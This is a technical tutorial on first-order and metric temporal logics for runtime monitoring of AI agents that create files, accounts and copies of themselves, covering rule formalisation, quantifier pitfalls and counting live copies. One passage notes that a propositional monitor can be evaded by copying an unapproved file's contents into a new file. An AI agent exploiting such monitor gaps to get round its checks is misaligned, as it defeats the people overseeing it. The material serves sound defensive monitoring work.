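# First-order and parametric temporal logics for agents that create unbounded objects

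## Why a fixed list of propositions fails when an agent creates new objects

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets an answer" or "the door never opens before the alarm is off". Engineers use these languages to specify what a program must and must not do, precisely enough for another program to check. The usual choice for checking software as it runs is linear temporal logic (LTL), which *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) calls the "quasi-standard" of the field. LTL formulas are built from propositions, which are yes-or-no facts, and whoever writes the rule fixes the list in advance.

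First-order temporal logics add variables and quantifiers, so that a rule can begin "for every file f". Parametric methods get a similar effect by checking a simple rule separately for each object. Both need more computing resources than LTL, including memory. Havelund and Peled (2018), in *Runtime Verification*, call monitoring in the first-order case "drastically more challenging". According to *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties*, a fixed amount of memory is enough to monitor a propositional rule, however long the system runs.

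So LTL is worth keeping wherever it works, but it often doesn't work for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, and many of those actions create new objects, such as files, accounts, processes and copies of the agent. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one model creates subagents while it works, so nobody can list them before the run starts. A rule about such objects has to cover ones that don't exist when someone writes the rule.

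### Events, traces and the sharing rule

An event is a named action with its data values, such as share(f1, bob). Six kinds of event are enough to describe a simple agent that handles files and starts copies of itself.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| create(f) | the agent creates file f |
| approve(u, f) | user u approves file f |
| share(f, r) | the agent shares file f with recipient r |
| delete(f) | the agent deletes file f |
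| spawn(p, c) | process p starts copy c |
| stop(c) | copy c stops |

An object is anything with an identifier that the agent can create, here the files and the copies. A trace is the sequence of events a system has produced, in time order. Each position in the trace is a time point, numbered from 0, and has a timestamp, which is the clock time of its event.

Suppose an agent may share a file only if someone approved that same file within the last 24 hours. The usual guardrails for agents have trouble enforcing this rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes typical guardrail rules as inspecting the pending call and, at most, a flag set earlier in the session. A flag is not enough for this rule, because the approval has to match the file and be recent.

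### The operators of LTL

To apply LTL, one first chooses the propositions, say `created`, `approved`, `shared` and `deleted`, with `spawned` and `stopped` for the copies. Each event then makes one of them true at its time point, so that approve(ana, f1) makes `approved` true there. Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (written →), and with operators that look forwards or backwards along the trace:

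- `always φ` holds at a time point if φ holds there and at every later one. `always not deleted` means that the agent never deletes anything.
- `eventually φ` holds if φ holds now or at some later time point. `eventually approved` means that an approval comes sooner or later.
- `once φ` holds if φ holds now or held at some earlier time point. `once approved` means that there has been an approval.
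- `φ since ψ` holds if ψ held at some time point up to now, and φ has held at every time point after that one, the present included. `(not stopped) since spawned` means that a copy started and no copy has stopped since.

Bauer and colleagues define LTL with future operators only. The basic operators are "next", which refers to the following time point, and "until", the future counterpart of "since": `φ until ψ` requires ψ to hold now or later, and φ to hold at every time point before that. We can define the other operators from these two and "since". `eventually φ` is `true until φ`, `once φ` is `true since φ`, and `always φ` is `not eventually not φ`.

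With the past operators, a first attempt at the sharing rule is short:

`always (shared → once approved)`

We can also state the rule with future operators, by saying that the agent either never shares or shares nothing until an approval comes. For this rule, the choice between past and future operators is mostly a matter of taste, but Havelund and Peled note that some rules are much more compact with past operators.

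The formula omits the 24-hour deadline because LTL orders time points without measuring the time between them. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds quantifiers and puts time intervals on the temporal operators. The formula is wrong even if we ignore the deadline.

### One "approved" flag for all files

Here is a morning's work by the agent, with the propositions that each event makes true.

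| Time point | Timestamp | Event | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 09:00 | create(f1) | `created` |
| 1 | 09:02 | create(f2) | `created` |
| 2 | 09:10 | approve(ana, f1) | `approved` |
| 3 | 09:15 | share(f2, bob) | `shared` |

Ana approved f1, but the agent sent Bob f2, which breaks the sharing rule. The formula still holds because `shared` is true only at time point 3 and `approved` was true at time point 2, so the trace passes.

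No LTL formula over these propositions can express the rule. If the last event had been share(f1, bob), which the rule permits, the right-hand column would be exactly the same. An LTL formula's value depends only on that column, so every formula has the same value on both traces and must either accept the forbidden share or reject the permitted one. The two cases differ only in which file is shared, and converting the events to propositions removed that information.

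The same thing can happen with real recordings. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs against general rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". One recording, from a collection of attacks on tool-using agents called STAC, contains four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion and a deletion. For the general rules, the conversion to events keeps only the type of each action and the number of the recording. This leaves an approval followed by a destructive action, both in recording 395, so the check raises no alarm. It would also raise no alarm if the confirmation had been for a different record. To tie an approval to its object, they propose refined rules that also use the data values.

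### One proposition per object

The obvious repair is to give each file its own propositions: `approved_f1`, `approved_f2` and so on, and `shared_f1_bob` for each pair of a file and a recipient. The rule becomes a long conjunction (a list of conditions joined by "and"), with one conjunct per pair:

`always (shared_f1_bob → once approved_f1)`

This works for the trace above. At time point 3, `shared_f2_bob` is true but `approved_f2` has never been true, so the conjunct for f2 and Bob correctly fails.

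The rule also becomes long. With m files and n recipients, it has m × n conjuncts, so 1,000 files and 100 recipients give 100,000 conjuncts built from 101,000 propositions. Even with names as short as these, a rule that fits on one line in English takes nearly five megabytes of text.

Still, size alone doesn't rule out a fixed list. Checking a recorded trace against an LTL formula takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the length of the trace, so a computer can check 100,000 conjuncts against a day's events. This rule also applies regardless of the recipient, so a single proposition for "the agent shared f1 with somebody" would cut the list to 1,000 conjuncts. A rule under which Ana approves a file for Bob but not for Carol would still need a proposition for each pair of file and recipient. Tools that translate the whole formula into one automaton (a machine with an explicit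 list of states) are less practical here. Even without the 24-hour condition, a deterministic automaton needs a separate state for every set of files that could have been approved so far. For 1,000 files, that makes 2^1000 states, while a program could store the same information in 1,000 bits.

The fixed list fails when the agent creates a 1,001st file, f1001, after the rule is in place and shares it with Bob. The formula contains no proposition about f1001, so sharing it makes none of the formula's propositions true. All 100,000 implications hold trivially, and the trace passes. The check misses any violation involving the new file and gives no warning. An agent could therefore send out the contents of an unapproved file by first copying them into a new one.

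Neither of the two natural patches is satisfactory. The monitor could reject every event about an unlisted file, but it would then reject the share even when Ana has approved f1001. Alternatively, a script could add 100 new conjuncts after each create event. This can work during a run, but the quantification ("for every file, add this") then happens in the script, outside the logic and without a stated meaning. The monitor also loses its fixed memory bound, and there is no finished formula against which to verify the agent before it runs.

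A recent software project shows how little of this anyone can list beforehand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript toolkit Bun, had Anthropic's model Claude translate Bun into Rust in May 2026, using about 50 automated workflows over 11 days. After the translation was merged, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, an overnight workflow looked for unnecessary copying of data and opened a separate pull request (a proposed change for a human to review) for each case. The number of pull requests depended on what the agents found.

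Anthropic's documentation mentions caps on how many agents a single workflow run can spawn. Propositional logic can be enough when such a cap covers every object a rule is about, but a cap on agents doesn't limit how many files those agents write.

### Three questions to ask of a rule

Whether quantifiers are affordable depends on what one wants to know about the rule.

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. Satisfiability can therefore be checked before there is an agent to test. Suppose the requirements say that an agent must create a file at some point, must eventually share something after every creation, and must never share anything. No trace meets all three. Without the first requirement, the other two can be satisfied by an agent that creates nothing, which is probably not what their author intended.

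Model checking takes a model of the system, typically a graph of states and transitions, and decides whether every possible run of that model satisfies the formula. If every run does, the agent's future runs will satisfy it too, provided the model accurately represents the agent.

Trace checking decides whether one recorded finite trace satisfies the formula. A monitor reads the trace as it grows, decides this again after each new event, and reports violations.

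Satisfiability, model checking and trace checking are all decidable for LTL, so for each one there is an algorithm that always finds the right answer. Satisfiability and model checking are PSPACE-complete. The memory they need grows only polynomially with the input, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Trace checking takes far less computation, as we saw with the 100,000 conjuncts.

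Adding quantifiers makes satisfiability undecidable, as Bauer and colleagues prove for their first-order extension of LTL. Model checking also becomes undecidable in general when the model can keep introducing new values, but Bauer and colleagues show that it stays decidable for their logic on models with finitely many states. Trace checking stays feasible for suitable formulas, because a finite trace contains only finitely many values to try.

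Trace checking is therefore the most dependable of the three for an agent that creates objects without limit. Its obvious weakness is that a finite trace covers only the beginning of what the agent will do.

### Why some violations show in a finite trace

For some rules, a finite beginning of a trace is enough to show any violation. A finite trace u is a bad prefix of a rule if no infinite continuation of u satisfies the rule. In symbols, uΣ^ω ∩ L = ∅, where Σ^ω is the set of all infinite traces and L is the set of infinite traces that satisfy the rule. A safety property is a rule for which every violating infinite trace starts with a bad prefix. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and if the bad thing does happen, it happens at a definite time point.

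The sharing rule is a safety property. Once share(f2, bob) has occurred without a recent approval of f2, the violation is permanent. If Ana approves f2 a minute later, that does not undo it, because the rule depends only on the 24 hours before the share. For the same reason, every formula of the form `always φ` is a safety property if φ refers only to the present and the past.

No finite trace violates "The agent eventually deletes every file it creates", because the agent could still delete any remaining files later. A monitor therefore never has grounds to report a violation. With a deadline, as in "The agent deletes every file within 30 days of creating it", the requirement becomes a safety property. A monitor can report a violation as soon as the trace reaches a timestamp past a file's deadline with the file still there.

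A monitor that reports only bad prefixes also never has to retract a report, because no continuation of a bad prefix can satisfy the formula. Bauer and colleagues give the example of `a until b` on a trace in which only a has occurred so far. Treated as complete, this trace violates the formula, but once b arrives, the longer trace satisfies it, so a monitor that simply repeats the trace check has to reverse its verdict.

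Detecting a bad prefix as early as possible can be difficult, however. Suppose the rulebook contains both "after every creation, the agent eventually shares something" and "the agent never shares anything". The first create event makes a violation inevitable, although the agent has done nothing forbidden yet. To detect this, a monitor has to determine whether any continuation could still comply. This is the satisfiability question again, and Bauer and colleagues prove that with quantifiers this too is undecidable. The sharing rule avoids this difficulty because, until the agent makes a forbidden share, it can comply by sharing nothing more. The shortest bad prefix therefore ends at the forbidden share, and a monitor can recognise it from the past alone.

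## Writing a rule that covers every object

MFOTL, the extension of LTL with quantifiers and time intervals, keeps the data values that LTL throws away. Instead of the proposition `approved`, a formula contains `approve(u, f)`, where u and f are variables. The whole sharing rule, deadline included, fits on one line:

`always ∀f ∀r. (share(f, r) → once[0,24h] ∃u. approve(u, f))`

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The formula means that at every time point, for every file f and recipient r, if the agent shares f with r, then at some time point in the last 24 hours some user u approved f. The formula doesn't list individual files, so it covers f1001 even before the agent creates it.

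### What a formula may contain

Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, start from a signature, which is a finite set of constants and a finite set of predicates, each with a fixed number of arguments. For our agent the predicates are the event names. A term is a variable or a constant, and formulas have these forms:

- `t = t'` and `t < t'`, which compare two terms;
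- `p(t1, …, tn)`, a predicate with the right number of terms;
- `not φ`, `φ and ψ`, and `∃x. φ`;
- `previous_I φ`, `next_I φ`, `φ since_I ψ` and `φ until_I ψ`, where I is an interval.

An interval is a range of natural numbers, possibly with no upper bound. Timestamps are also natural numbers, so whoever writes the rule must choose a unit. If the unit is seconds, [0,24h] means the numbers from 0 to 86,400.

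Everything else is an abbreviation. `∀x. φ` is `not ∃x. not φ`, and `φ → ψ` is `(not φ) or ψ`. The remaining temporal operators are defined from "since" and "until" as in LTL, but each now has an interval: `once_I φ` is `true since_I φ`, `eventually_I φ` is `true until_I φ`, and `always_I φ` is `not eventually_I not φ`. If an operator is written without an interval, its interval is [0,∞).

### When a formula is true

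At each time point, every predicate has a relation, meaning a set of tuples of values. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains how to get relations from events. The event approve(ana, f1) makes the relation of `approve` equal to {(ana, f1)} at its time point and leaves the other events' relations empty. If several events share a time point, the relations hold more tuples. The relations are finite, but their values come from an infinite domain.

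The 2008 definition also requires that timestamps never decrease, although neighbouring time points may have the same one, and that time always moves on eventually. The domain and the value of each constant are the same at every time point.

A formula's truth depends on the time point i and on a binding v, which gives each variable a value. The timestamp of time point i is τ_i.

- `p(t1, …, tn)` holds at i if the values of the terms form a tuple in p's relation at i.
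- `t = t'` holds if both terms have the same value, and `t < t'` if the first value is smaller in a fixed ordering of the domain.
- `not φ` holds if φ does not, and `φ and ψ` holds if both parts do.
- `∃x. φ` holds at i under v if φ holds at i after we change v to give x some value d, for at least one d in the domain.
- `previous_I φ` holds at i if i > 0, τ_i − τ_(i−1) lies in I, and φ holds at i − 1. `next_I φ` is its mirror image at i + 1.
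- `φ since_I ψ` holds at i if there is a j ≤ i such that τ_i − τ_j lies in I, ψ holds at j, and φ holds at every k with j < k ≤ i.
- `φ until_I ψ` holds at i if there is a j ≥ i such that τ_j − τ_i lies in I, ψ holds at j, and φ holds at every k with i ≤ k < j.

The temporal clauses change the time point but not the binding. If f stands for f2 at the moment of sharing, it still stands for f2 while we search the past, so the approval we find must be for the same file. *Theory MFOTL* defines truth by essentially the same clauses in the proof assistant Isabelle, so that a computer can check proofs about the logic.

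In the previous section's example, Ana approved f1 at 09:10 and the agent sent Bob f2 at 09:15. At time point 3, the relation of `share` is {(f2, bob)}, so the left side of the implication is true only when f = f2 and r = bob. For the infinitely many other pairs of values, the left side is false and the implication holds. All four time points lie within the last 24 hours, but the only tuple in any `approve` relation is (ana, f1). No value of u makes `approve(u, f2)` true, so the formula fails, and the binding identifies the file that was shared without approval and its recipient.

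If the agent had sent f1 instead, u = ana would have worked. Ana's approval also expires, so sharing f1 is still allowed at 09:10 the next day but is a violation at 09:11.

### Three more rules

**Every account created is closed within 30 days.** The six events don't cover accounts, so we add open(a) and close(a).

`always ∀a. (open(a) → eventually[0,30d] close(a))`

Read aloud: whenever the agent opens an account a, it closes that same account a at some time point within the next 30 days.

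**A stopped copy never acts again.** Let act(c) mean that copy c does anything other than stop.

`always ∀c. (act(c) → not once stop(c))`

This formula means that whenever a copy acts, it has not stopped at any time point up to now. We could also look forwards, with `always ∀c. (stop(c) → always not act(c))`. The two are equivalent because both forbid a copy from acting once it has stopped. The first is usually better because some tools reject a future operator with no time limit inside the rule.

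**No process writes to a file created by another process without that process's consent.** The event list is not enough for this rule because create(f) doesn't record who created the file. A predicate has a fixed number of arguments, so we can't add the creator to create(f) and need a new predicate, make(q, f), for "process q creates f". We also need write(p, f) for "process p writes to f" and consent(q, p, f) for "q allows p to write to f".

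`always ∀p ∀q ∀f. ((write(p, f) and once make(q, f) and p ≠ q) → once consent(q, p, f))`

In English, the formula means that whenever a process p writes to a file f that a different process q created, q has at some point allowed p to write to f. All three variables have to match, so permission for another file or another writer doesn't count.

The English rule leaves open whether q can withdraw consent. In the formula as written, one consent lasts forever. If q can withdraw it with an event `revoke(q, p, f)`, the right-hand side should become `(not revoke(q, p, f)) since consent(q, p, f)`. The manual of the California Institute of Technology's *DejaVu* (2020), a monitoring tool for first-order past-time logic, similarly defines an open file as one that somebody has opened and nobody has closed since.

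Nor does the formula extend p's permission to copies that p spawns. A version covering all of p's descendants needs recursion, which MFOTL lacks.

### What "every file" ranges over

In all four rules, an event on the left of the arrow mentions the variables that ∀ introduces. Such a guard makes the range of ∀ fairly unimportant, because values outside the event satisfy the implication anyway. Without a guard, the range can decide everything. Suppose we want every file to have an approval by the time the agent's main copy, c0, stops:

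`always (stop(c0) → ∀f. once ∃u. approve(u, f))`

Consider three traces, with f ranging over file names. In trace A, the agent creates f1, Ana approves it, and c0 stops. Trace B is the same except that the agent also creates f2 and deletes it before c0 stops. In trace C, the agent creates f2 and keeps it. Nobody approves f2 in trace B or C.

| ∀f ranges over | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
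| all file names | violated | violated | violated |
| files in the current event | holds | holds | holds |
| files seen so far | holds | violated | violated |
| files that exist now | holds | holds | violated |

The first row is MFOTL. There are infinitely many possible file names but only finitely many approvals, so the rule fails whenever c0 stops, even if everyone has been careful.

The second row is LTL-FO, the first-order logic of Bauer and colleagues. Its quantifiers have the form `∀f: p. φ` and range over the values that the predicate p has in the current event. The event stop(c0) contains no file, so there is nothing to check. Bauer and colleagues chose this range so that a monitor never has to try values from an infinite domain. They accept that the logic therefore cannot express some policies, such as a condition on every phone number that is not in the contact list. *Early Verification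 of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) also places guard-like restrictions on MFOTL's quantifiers, to formalise legal rules about data.

DejaVu lets users choose which values a quantifier covers. According to the California Institute of Technology manual, `forall` covers the values seen so far, and the capitalized `Forall` covers all values. The two give opposite verdicts on trace A.

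For the last row, Yahav, Reps and colleagues, in *Verifying Temporal Heap Properties Specified via Evolution Logic*, give each state its own domain, containing only the objects that exist there. They designed the logic for Java programs that keep allocating objects and threads, and it has operators for when an object is created and when it ceases to exist.

The last row is probably what the person asking for this rule had in mind. Yahav and colleagues point out that a constant domain can model the same thing, if less naturally. In MFOTL we write the condition out:

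`always (stop(c0) → ∀f. (((not delete(f)) since create(f)) → once ∃u. approve(u, f)))`

The rule covers a file if the agent created it and has not deleted it since. This condition is a longer form of the guard, but the extra symbols are worthwhile because a reader can see which files the rule covers without knowing a particular tool's conventions.

### Files that merge, split or come back

A fixed domain also determines what counts as the same object. *A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics* (Gadducci and Trotta, 2021) describes a system that alternates between two states, with an item i that appears only in the first. The system could be destroying and recreating one item, or reusing a name for different items. With a fixed domain, i is the same value each time. If an agent deletes report.txt and writes a new report.txt an hour later, the old approval still satisfies the sharing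 rule.

Counterpart semantics avoids the assumption. It goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who denied that one individual can exist in several possible worlds. Each state has its own objects, and a relation links an object to its counterparts in the next state. Gadducci, Laretto and Trotta (2023), in *Specification and verification of a linear-time temporal logic for graph transformation*, build a first-order temporal logic on this idea. Here is a small example with files:

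| State | Files | Links to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a, b | a → m, b → m |
| 1 | m, n | m → m1, m → m2 |
| 2 | m1, m2 | |

Files a and b merge into m in state 1, and m splits into m1 and m2 in state 2. File n is new in state 1 because no link leads to it, and it is gone in state 2 because no link leaves it. A variable follows the links, so if x stands for a in state 0, it stands for m in state 1.

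Gadducci and colleagues express these changes with short formulas. The formula `∃y. x = y` means that x is present. `present(x) and not next present(x)` means that x is about to disappear, which is true of n in state 1. `x ≠ y and eventually x = y` means that x and y will merge, which is true of a and b in state 0.

When an object m splits into m1 and m2, `next φ` holds for m if at least one of these counterparts satisfies φ. `next encrypted(x)` is therefore true of m even if m1 is encrypted and m2 is not. Gadducci and colleagues add a second operator, "next-forall", which requires every counterpart to satisfy φ. It holds trivially for an object with no counterparts, so we need both operators to require that m survives and that all its counterparts are encrypted.

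Splitting also complicates "until". Suppose m is locked in state 1. In state 2, its counterpart m1 is locked but its other counterpart, m2, is not. In state 3, m1 has disappeared, and m2 has a counterpart that is encrypted. Then `locked(x) until encrypted(x)` holds for m in state 1, because the definition requires only a suitable counterpart in each state, and m1 qualifies in state 2 and m2's counterpart in state 3. Yet no single line of descent stayed locked until it was encrypted. The usual LTL law that `φ until ψ` equals `ψ or (φ and next (φ until ψ))` fails here. Gadducci and colleagues prove that it holds if no object can split.

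Even the meaning of "always" depends on the logic. For Gadducci and colleagues, `always private(f)` requires f to have a private counterpart in every later state, so deleting f makes the formula false. Yahav and colleagues, whose objects can appear and disappear but never merge or split, define "always" as "not eventually not". A deleted file can't become public, so under their definition deleting f doesn't make the formula false.

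For event logs, MFOTL is usually enough. If the agent merges f1 and f2 into f3, the sharing rule treats f3 as a file that nobody has approved, which is the safer default. If f3 should inherit approvals, we have to write that into the rule using a merge event. Counterpart semantics becomes attractive when we model the system's states themselves and state changes can merge or copy objects.

### Mistakes that look right

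Quantified formulas are easy to get subtly wrong, and each of the following could pass a quick review.

The first mistake loses the link between the approval and the file:

`always ∀f ∀r. (share(f, r) → once[0,24h] ∃u ∃f. approve(u, f))`

The inner `∃f` introduces a new variable with the same name as the outer one. This formula holds on the trace approve(ana, f1), share(f2, bob), just as the LTL version did. DejaVu rejects such a formula. The California Institute of Technology manual lists reusing an outer variable's name as an error, but the definition of MFOTL allows it.

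Putting a quantifier on the wrong side of a temporal operator changes who has to do the approving. Suppose an organisation wants one person to answer for everything the agent shares, whoever that person is. The quantifier then belongs outside "always":

`∃u. always ∀f ∀r. (share(f, r) → once[0,24h] approve(u, f))`

If the formula starts with `always ∃u.` instead, u can be a different person each time. The trace approve(ana, f1), share(f1, bob), approve(dan, f2), share(f2, bob) breaks the intended rule but satisfies the second formula. Yahav and colleagues draw the same distinction for a program's pointer variable x. Putting the quantifier outside `always` requires x to point to the same object throughout the run, whereas putting it inside only requires that x never be null.

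Swapping the order of ∀ and "always" doesn't change a rule's meaning in MFOTL, because both orders cover every combination of a value and a time point. Goranko and Rumberg (2020), in *Supplement to Temporal Logic*, derive the less obvious direction, from `∀x always φ` to `always ∀x φ`, for constant domains. The order does matter when quantifiers cover only the objects that currently exist, because a rule that starts with `∀f. always` then applies only to files present at the start. If the agent starts with f1, later creates f2 and sends f2 to Bob without approval, the rule still holds. I'd call this the most dangerous mistake for an agent that makes its own files, because it exempts the new files the rule was meant to cover.

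It is also tempting to collect all the variables at the front:

`always ∀f ∀r ∀u. (share(f, r) → once[0,24h] approve(u, f))`

The formula now requires approval from every possible approver instead of just one. On the trace approve(ana, f1), share(f1, bob), which complies with the sharing rule, the formula fails for u = dan because Dan hasn't approved anything. The mistake is tempting because r does belong at the front. "If there is a recipient, then …" is equivalent to "for every recipient, if …" as long as r appears only on the left of the arrow, but an ∃ on the right stays an ∃.

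Experts slip here too. The MonPoly paper by Basin and colleagues discusses a policy under which a manager must approve every published report within six days, and formalises it as

`always ∀r ∀m. (publish(r) → eventually[0,6] approve(m, r))`

Taken literally, this requires approval from every value in an infinite domain, so any publication violates it. To find violations in practice, they recommend searching for `publish(r) and not eventually[0,6] ∃m. approve(m, r)`, which correctly finds reports that no manager approved in time. This query is not the negation of their first formula, although they present it as a rewriting.

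The last mistake is an existential where the rule needs a universal:

`always ∃f ∃r. (share(f, r) → once[0,24h] ∃u. approve(u, f))`

On the trace approve(ana, f1), share(f2, bob), the formula is true because f can be f9. The agent isn't sharing f9, so the left side of the implication is false and the implication is true. An unshared file can be chosen in the same way on any trace, so nothing the agent does can violate this formula. The opposite mistake, writing "and" instead of the arrow after ∀, gives a formula that fails at every time point, which somebody will notice within minutes. A rule that never fails can go unnoticed in a monitor for years, so it makes sense to try each new rule on a trace that should violate it.

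### The freeze quantifier

Some logics have only a restricted form of quantification. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) adds a freeze quantifier to metric temporal logic, which is LTL with time intervals. Each event stores its data values in named registers, such as `file` or `user`. The formula `freeze x[file]. φ` gives x the value in the register `file` at the current time point, and x keeps that value when parts of φ are evaluated at other time points. A register holds exactly one value at a time, so "for some value in the register" and "for every value in the register" mean the same thing.

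Klaedtke (2024), in *POLÍMON*, a paper on a monitoring tool with this quantifier, uses a system whose agents issue tickets. An agent must wait 100 milliseconds before issuing another:

`always freeze a[agent], n[id]. (ticket(a, n) → not eventually(0,100ms] freeze m[id]. ticket(a, m))`

The round bracket in (0,100ms] excludes 0, so the ticket doesn't count against itself. In Klaedtke's example trace, Bob issues tickets 8 and 11 88 milliseconds apart, and POLÍMON reports a violation. Tickets that other agents issue in between don't matter, because the variable a still stands for Bob.

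This is enough for the sharing rule as well:

`always freeze f[file], r[recipient]. (share(f, r) → once[0,24h] freeze u[user]. approve(u, f))`

Freezing works because each variable's value is in the event at the time point where we freeze it. If the agent creates ten files at a single time point, one register can't hold them all, so we have to log them at ten separate time points.

A more serious limit concerns values that don't occur in any event. Suppose a company keeps a list of reviewers, and every reviewer on it must approve a file before the agent shares it. With `reviewer` as a relation that stays the same at every time point, MFOTL can express this:

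`always ∀f ∀r. (share(f, r) → ∀u. (reviewer(u) → once[0,24h] approve(u, f)))`

The freeze quantifier can't express the rule that every reviewer must approve a file before it is shared. The trace approve(ana, f1), share(f1, bob) obeys this rule if Ana is the only reviewer and breaks it if Dan is also a reviewer. Dan appears in no event, so no register ever holds his name, and a freeze formula that doesn't name him has the same value in both cases. Adding his name to the formula would help only until the company hires another reviewer.

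## Counting objects and following chains of copies

"At most 50 copies may be alive at once" is a limit on all the copies taken together. With quantifiers alone, we can express it only by forbidding 51 different live copies:

`always not ∃c1 … ∃c51. (alive(c1) and … and alive(c51) and c1 ≠ c2 and …)`

Here `alive(c)` is short for "some process spawned c, and c has not stopped since". The formula needs 51 variables and 1,275 inequalities, one for each pair. We can replace the inequalities with `c1 < c2 and c2 < c3 and …`, which needs only 50 comparisons, but checking the rule still takes a lot of memory. A monitor that adds the conditions one at a time has to store, about halfway through, every increasing sequence of 25 live copies. With 51 copies alive, there are about 250 trillion such sequences. Limits on sums are even harder to express. Some versions of MFOTL allow terms such as `a1 +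 a2`, but a sum written this way covers only a fixed number of amounts, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

### Aggregation

Aggregation operators compute one value from many bindings. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, write them in the form

`y ← Ω(t; g) φ`

where Ω is CNT (count), SUM, AVG (average), MIN, MAX or MED (median), t is a term and g is a list of grouping variables. To evaluate the formula at a time point:

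1. Find every binding that satisfies φ there.
2. Put the bindings that agree on the variables in g into one group.
3. Take the value of t from each binding in the group, keeping repeats.
4. Apply Ω to these values. The result is y.

If the values in a group are 1, 1 and 2, CNT gives 3 and SUM gives 4. Grouping works as it does in SQL, the standard language for database queries.

With grouping variables, a group exists only if it contains at least one binding. Otherwise every possible user name would form a group with a count of 0, and no monitor could list them all. Upper limits still work as expected, but a lower limit such as "every process has at least one live copy" misses exactly the processes that have none. Without grouping variables, there is a single group, and its count can be 0.

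### The withdrawal limit

Basin and colleagues illustrate their monitor MonPoly with a rule against fraud, under which each user may withdraw at most $10,000 in any 30 days. In the notation above, the rule is

`always ∀s ∀u. ((s ← SUM(a; u) once[0,30d] (withdraw(u, a) and tp(i))) → s ≤ 10000)`

The built-in predicate `tp(i)` is true when i is the number of the current time point. The example log has five lines, with timestamps in days. The last column shows the sums the formula computes.

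| Time point | Day | Withdrawals | Sums over the last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Alice 6,000 | Alice 6,000 |
| 1 | 20 | Bob 300, Dan 300 | Alice 6,000; Bob 300; Dan 300 |
| 2 | 20 | Charlie 2,000 | Alice 6,000; Bob 300; Dan 300; Charlie 2,000 |
| 3 | 30 | Alice 6,000 | Alice 12,000; Bob 300; Dan 300; Charlie 2,000 |
| 4 | 60 | Charlie 9,000 | Alice 6,000; Charlie 9,000 |

MonPoly reports one violation, `@30. (time-point 3): (12000,Alice)`. Charlie withdrew $11,000 in total, but the two withdrawals are 40 days apart, so no 30-day window contains both.

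Without the predicate `tp(i)`, MonPoly would report nothing. The bindings that satisfy a formula form a set, which can't contain the same binding twice. On day 30, both of Alice's withdrawals give u = Alice and a = 6000, so their bindings would merge into one and the sum would be 6,000. With `tp(i)`, the bindings differ because i is 0 in one and 3 in the other. The predicate has to be inside `once`, where i is the time point of the withdrawal. Outside it, i would be the current time point for both withdrawals, and their bindings would merge again.

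Even the correct formula treats two $6,000 withdrawals by Alice at the same time point as one. Logging each withdrawal at its own time point or adding a transaction number to the event prevents this.

The formula also checks every user's sum at every time point, whoever is withdrawing. If Bob took out $20 on day 35, MonPoly would report Alice a second time. To report users only when they make a withdrawal themselves, we can add `∃b. withdraw(u, b)` to the left of the arrow.

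### Counting the copies that are alive

With CNT, the limit on copies fits on one line:

`always ∀n. ((n ← CNT(c) ((not stop(c)) since ∃p. spawn(p, c))) → n ≤ 50)`

This time each live copy should count once, however many records it appears in, so repeats should merge. The formula therefore omits `tp(i)` and binds the parent with `∃p`. If p were free, a copy listed with different parents in two records would count twice.

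To try the rule on a short trace, we lower the limit to 2. The agent's main copy is c0.

| Time point | Event | Live copies | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | spawn(c0, c1) | c1 | 1 |
| 1 | spawn(c0, c2) | c1, c2 | 2 |
| 2 | stop(c1) | c2 | 1 |
| 3 | spawn(c2, c3) | c2, c3 | 2 |
| 4 | spawn(c3, c4) | c2, c3, c4 | 3 |
| 5 | stop(c2) | c3, c4 | 2 |

The only violation is at time point 4. At time point 3 the agent has started three copies, but c1 has stopped, so the rule correctly allows it. The main copy doesn't count because no event in the trace spawned it. If it should count, the limit has to be one lower.

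We might prefer a separate limit for each process, which means grouping by the parent:

`n ← CNT(c; p) ((not stop(c)) since spawn(p, c))`

At time point 4, this gives n = 1 for each of c0, c2 and c3. Even a limit of one live copy per process would allow the whole trace from time point 2 onwards, as well as a chain of a thousand copies in which each starts the next. To limit the copying that a process causes, we have to count all its descendants, meaning the copies it starts, the copies those start, and so on.

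### Why first-order logic can't follow a chain

A process `c` is a child of `p` if `once spawn(p, c)` holds, and a grandchild if `∃x. (once spawn(p, x) and once spawn(x, c))` holds. Each further generation needs another variable, so a formula built this way only reaches a fixed depth. Covering descendants at every depth requires the transitive closure of `spawn`, which links each process to everything reachable from it in one or more steps.

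Ordinary first-order logic can't define descent along a chain of copies, because every first-order query is local. Whether a pair of objects belongs to the answer depends only on what lies within some fixed distance of the two, and the formula determines that distance. Dong, Libkin and Wong use this property for many such proofs in *Local properties of query languages*. A long enough chain of copies contains objects a and b that are far from each other and from both ends, with a earlier in the chain. Within the fixed distance, the surroundings of a and b look exactly alike. A first-order formula must therefore give "b descends from a" and "a descends from b" the same truth value, although only the first is true.

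Adding counting to first-order logic doesn't let it define which copies descend from which. Dong and colleagues prove that first-order logic with grouping and aggregates still has the "bounded degree property", which means that if each object in the input has only a few links, the answer can contain only a limited number of different link counts, however large the input is. In a chain of n copies, each copy has at most one parent and one child, but the numbers of descendants run from 0 to n − 1, so a query that linked every copy to its descendants would exceed that limit on a long enough chain.

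These proofs are about a single database, but a trace is a timed sequence of databases. In *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, Zingg, Krstić and colleagues only conjecture that MFOTL can't express transitive closure either.

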